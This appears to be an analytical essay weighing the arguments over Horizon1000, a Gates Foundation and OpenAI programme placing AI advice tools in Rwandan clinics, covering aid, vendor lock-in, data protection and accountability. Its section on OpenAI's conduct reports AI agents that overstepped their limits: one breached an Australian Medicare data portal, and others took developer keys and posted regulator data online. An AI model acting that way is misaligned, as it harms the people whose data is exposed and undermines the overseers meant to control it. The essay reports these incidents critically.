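Horizon1000 could provide the large trial that was not feasible at Penda. If the first 50 Rwandan clinics each see 10,000 patients a year, they would see 139,000 in under four months. The health ministry could draw lots to decide which clinics get the tool first, then compare their patients with those at clinics still waiting, but it would have to draw the lots before the first clinics start using the tool. A trial that assigns whole clinics also needs more patients than one that assigns individual clinicians, and somebody would have to pay for the follow-up calls.

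## What are the arguments for and against the foundation working with OpenAI?

The best argument for the partnership is that clinics in poor countries would otherwise get useful AI late or not at all. The most serious objection is that the partners have published no terms on patient data, future prices or how a government could change supplier. They could answer much of that objection by publishing the terms.

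There is little criticism of Horizon1000 itself, and most of it comes from a comment on a health forum, an essay on aid and a column in a Rwandan newspaper. The more detailed criticism concerns a separate agreement between Rwanda and Anthropic. It is relevant where the two arrangements are alike, but it is not evidence about Horizon1000's terms.

### Access

According to allAfrica, Gates warned in Rwanda in July that AI will benefit only a narrow, rich part of the world if things "take their normal course", because of the profit motive and the location of data centres. He made the same argument in the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026).

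He is probably right that companies won't do all of this work for profit. Poor clinics can't pay much, and connecting a model to eBuzima earns a company little in other markets. The models are less of a problem, since several already answer health questions well in Kinyarwanda. The partners' money would therefore probably do the most good if spent on adapting tools and training staff.

Rwandan leaders present the work as their own priority. The health minister, Sabin Nsanzimana, called AI "the third major discovery to transform medicine", after vaccines and antibiotics, according to an opinion piece in allAfrica by a bioethics fellow at Harvard Medical School. After President Paul Kagame met Gates in July, Kagame's office said the two had discussed working together on health and AI "to advance Rwanda's development priorities" (allAfrica's *Kagame, Gates Discuss Cooperation in Health, AI,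 Agriculture* (2026)).

This is good evidence that the government wants AI, but weaker evidence that nurses and patients want these tools. A ministry short of staff and money also has reason to accept free help it would not have chosen to buy.

Moving early also has risks. Cullinan reported that Peter Sands of the Global Fund told the Davos panel that poorer countries might adopt AI faster, partly because richer ones regulate it more and partly because it threatens fewer jobs where posts are empty. Patients gain if clinics adopt a tool quickly because nobody else is available to do the work, but they bear more of the risk if adoption is quick because no regulator has checked the tool, as with AI Consult in Kenya.

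### Aid

Gates said in Davos that AI could help the world "get back on track" after the aid cuts, which raises the worry that governments will treat software as a substitute for aid. Suzman told Bishop in September that savings from AI cannot make up for the billions governments have cut.

The foundation's budget supports his argument. *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (Pollard, 2026) breaks down the foundation's $1 billion AI pledge into about $400 million for health, $400 million for education, $100 million for agriculture and $100 million for language data. The health share is about $200 million a year for two years. Suzman called the totals a "tiny proportion" of what technology companies spend on their commercial products, and said he would keep pressing the United States for aid.

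Gates later called for both "increased generosity" and "the smart use of AI" at a foundation event in September (Pollard, 2026, *Bill Gates pushes for 'smart use' of AI*). So the foundation and its critics largely agree that AI cannot replace aid. Politicians could still use AI to justify further aid cuts, but they seem to have little need for that justification, since 26 of the 34 wealthiest countries reduced their aid last year.

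AI cannot fully make up for disruptions to HIV aid. Gates expects Horizon1000 to focus partly on HIV patients, and Pollard reported that American disruptions to a global AIDS programme have impeded treatment in dozens of countries. An AI adviser's reminder to collect medicine does not help a patient whose clinic has none.

The foundation could have spent its share of the $50 million on drugs or salaries instead. But the free software and engineers' time in OpenAI's share would probably not have gone to African clinics otherwise.

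### Need

Sands told the same panel that AI projects should start from problems, and warned against "a whole bunch of tools needing a problem to fix". He was speaking about AI in health generally, and he supports some uses of it. The Global Fund has put $170 million over four years into AI that reads tuberculosis scans. Sands said there was no alternative to AI for reading scans in refugee camps in Chad, which had no radiologists.

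In that case, the fund knew exactly which job had no one to do it. Horizon1000's partners, by contrast, announced the supplier, the amount of funding and the number of clinics before naming a tool.

Neil Pakenham-Walsh made a similar criticism of Horizon1000 itself. He coordinates Healthcare Information For All, a network of 20,000 people who work to improve access to health information. In a comment on Cullinan's article, he wrote that the partners should first learn what information health workers need "rather than impose a technical fix", and should test each component rigorously. He had an interest of his own, since he also asked the partners to back his network's cause and suggested they fund its work with the WHO.

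Technology minister Paula Ingabire answers that Rwanda has specific problems in mind. She wants AI to provide decision support for malaria and to forecast demand for medicines so that clinics do not run out. *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (Gates Foundation, 2026) announces that the foundation has joined Wellcome and the Novo Nordisk Foundation in funding locally led evaluations of health AI. These evaluations would meet Pakenham-Walsh's second demand, for testing, if they include Horizon1000's tools.

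### Dependence and data

Wealthy countries once routinely required recipients to spend aid on goods and services from the donor country, a practice known as tied aid. OECD estimates suggest it can raise the cost of a project by 15 to 30%. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, argues that AI partnerships could bring it back without any formal requirement to buy. She says recipients start with free services, then develop data systems, habits and skills around them that make it harder to leave. She gives Horizon1000 as one example of aid that combines money with a supplier's technology.

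At the prices in the Penda trial, AI advice in clinics would be cheap, but giving everyone a free AI adviser at home could cost far more. The partners have not said who will pay for either after 2028, or for the trainers, engineers and internet connections the clinics will need.

How hard it would be to leave OpenAI depends on how developers build the tool. If the ministry controls a program that takes a nurse's question, adds the national guidelines and sends both to a model, it could switch to another company's model by changing that program and repeating the safety tests. If the tool is instead an OpenAI product that stores its own patient histories, the ministry would have to move the data and retrain thousands of staff.

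Working with a health charity is good for OpenAI's reputation, and nurses and officials who learn on its models may prefer them later. Conversations from rural clinics, in languages with little written data, could also help OpenAI improve its models. There is no public evidence that OpenAI will train on Rwandan patients' data, but the partners have not published a promise that it won't. Ingabire wants models "trained on our own data", so the terms need to specify who may use the data for training and who owns the result.

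Rwandan systems such as eBuzima hold patients' records, but a tool that relies on a model abroad has to send part of the record out of the country. Removing names, as Penda does, makes patients harder to identify, but a rare illness and a village may still be enough.

Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data in the country unless the regulator authorises storage abroad. UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) describes the country's Data Protection Office as a guardian of data ethics. Harris (2026) writes in *Is Anthropic building Rwanda’s AI future — or its dependence?* that the national AI policy also requires organisations that process personal data to check their security measures regularly. Without the programme's terms, it is unclear how these rules will apply to Horizon1000.

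Kenya, one of the countries Gates named for a later phase, has already had a dispute with World, a company founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. World paid people in cryptocurrency for scans of their eyes, and in 2023 Kenyan authorities accused it of misusing data. World denied this, but Kenya expelled the company, Harris wrote. World is separate from OpenAI, but Kenyan officials may still ask harder questions about data because of the dispute.

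The foundation's main defence against the charge of dependence is that it works with several suppliers. In May, the foundation and Anthropic pledged $200 million over four years for health, education and other sectors. Anthropic's half consists of technical support and credits for its model, Claude, George reported. A foundation director told Reuters that governments' fear of being locked in to one company had shaped the partnership's focus on public goods, including open language datasets. Open datasets help every developer, but they don't make a clinic's software easier to replace.

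Rwanda deals with more than one company too. In February it signed a three-year agreement with Anthropic that covers education, government software developers and health goals such as eliminating cervical cancer. A fuller debate about Horizon1000 might resemble the reaction to that deal. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance told Harris that the deal was "a nice way to put market capture", because government programmers would learn one company's tools. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, welcomed the access to advanced models but warned Rwanda to make sure Anthropic doesn't misuse its data.

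Sofi (2026), in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda’s Government. But Who is Accountable?*, argued that the agreement, though non-binding, creates a binding dependence. Sofi compared this with dependence on Huawei, which built about 70% of Africa's 4G network and which some governments now find too costly to replace.

Having two suppliers gives Rwanda more bargaining power. But if clinics use OpenAI's models and health planners use Anthropic's, each could still be stuck with its own supplier. A better safeguard would be to test at least two companies' models in the same clinic tool before more clinics adopt it.

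### Accountability

The Gates Foundation is a private body, and Rwandans cannot vote its leaders out. Its CEO, Suzman, told Edgecliffe-Johnson (2026) in *How the Gates Foundation’s CEO plans to shape its last 20 years* that its influence has never been greater, because aid cuts have left it with more of the burden.

In Rwanda the foundation also supports the AI Scaling Hub, crop biotechnology, a syringe factory and a fund for mothers and newborns, according to allAfrica's July list. A ministry with so many projects from one funder may hesitate to refuse a new one or to publish a bad result. There is no sign that this has happened with Horizon1000, and the disappointing main result of the foundation-funded trial at Penda was published.

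Sofi noted that no outside body had to review Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda, and the partners have not announced an outside review of Horizon1000 either. The Harvard bioethics fellow, who supports the programme, proposed that a group based in the health ministry and advised by ethicists, community health workers and patients vet each tool and monitor its performance in real clinics. This would answer much of the objection if the group had the power to stop a tool from being used.

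Gates's own interests are another concern. He co-founded Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and acknowledged in an August blog post a "potential bias" from his remaining financial ties to the technology industry. Pollard put his fortune at more than $100 billion, without saying how much of it is in Microsoft shares, and noted that he has pledged 99% of his remaining wealth to the foundation. Gates says his views are not motivated by profit. A $50 million programme is too small to affect Microsoft's value noticeably, so personal gain is a weak explanation for it. A more likely bias, which he would still have if he sold his shares, is the optimism of someone who has spent his life in software.

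The foundation has also set its own standard in *Principles guiding our work with AI* (October 2026), which Suzman opens with lessons from the foundation's first 25 years. These include listening to communities, collecting data on who is being left behind, building local capacity and supporting governments as they set their own priorities.

Horizon1000 does best on the last of these, given the ministers' support. The partners have not published any consultation with nurses or patients, baseline figures for the clinics, or the name of a Rwandan organisation that will maintain the tools. Suzman also objected that the people who shape AI are largely those who have always been first in line. Horizon1000 could broaden who uses AI, but OpenAI would still control the models.

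### OpenAI's conduct

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks itself, as well as answering questions) breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only in September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

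Nobody seems to have publicly linked this breach to Horizon1000. The closest is *Who Has Ultimate Control of the Ai Tools We Are Using* (2026), an allAfrica column by technology executive Carl Mabuka, but it is about other incidents, which OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. OpenAI's agents had found developer keys on the US Department of Education's website, and had collected information from the US markets regulator and posted it elsewhere online. The department reported no damage, and the regulator said no private information was involved.

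Mabuka supports Horizon1000 but asked who in Rwanda could switch off a foreign AI agent that misbehaved. He proposed judging the programme, when it reaches its thousandth clinic, by whether a Rwandan official can take back control "without phoning California".

A tool like AI Consult can do much less than these agents. It receives the notes from one visit and returns advice, so it cannot enter another system. The risk would grow if developers let the software search records across clinics or send referrals without a nurse's approval. To pass Mabuka's test, the ministry would need to control the connection between its records and the model, and be able to cut it.

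The three-month delay in Australia matters even for a simple advice tool, because if such a tool exposed patients' records, the ministry would need to know within days to warn the patients. A contract could require this, but it is not public whether Horizon1000's does.

A broader objection from AI safety is that a respected charity lends credibility to a company racing to build more powerful models. AI safety researchers do not appear to have made this case against Horizon1000 itself, but Gates shares some of the underlying worry. In September he said of AI systems, "We failed to build in the right human values".

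In reply to a similar concern about the foundation's language work, Suzman told Pollard that even if AI "was frozen right now", the foundation would still want to make existing tools usable in more languages. The same reasoning applies to clinics, since even the older model in the Penda trial gave mostly sound advice. The foundation can therefore support clinic tools even if OpenAI builds nothing more powerful. But it could also use another company's model, or one that Rwanda downloads and runs itself. The case for choosing OpenAI in particular depends on how much its engineers contribute and what terms it accepts.
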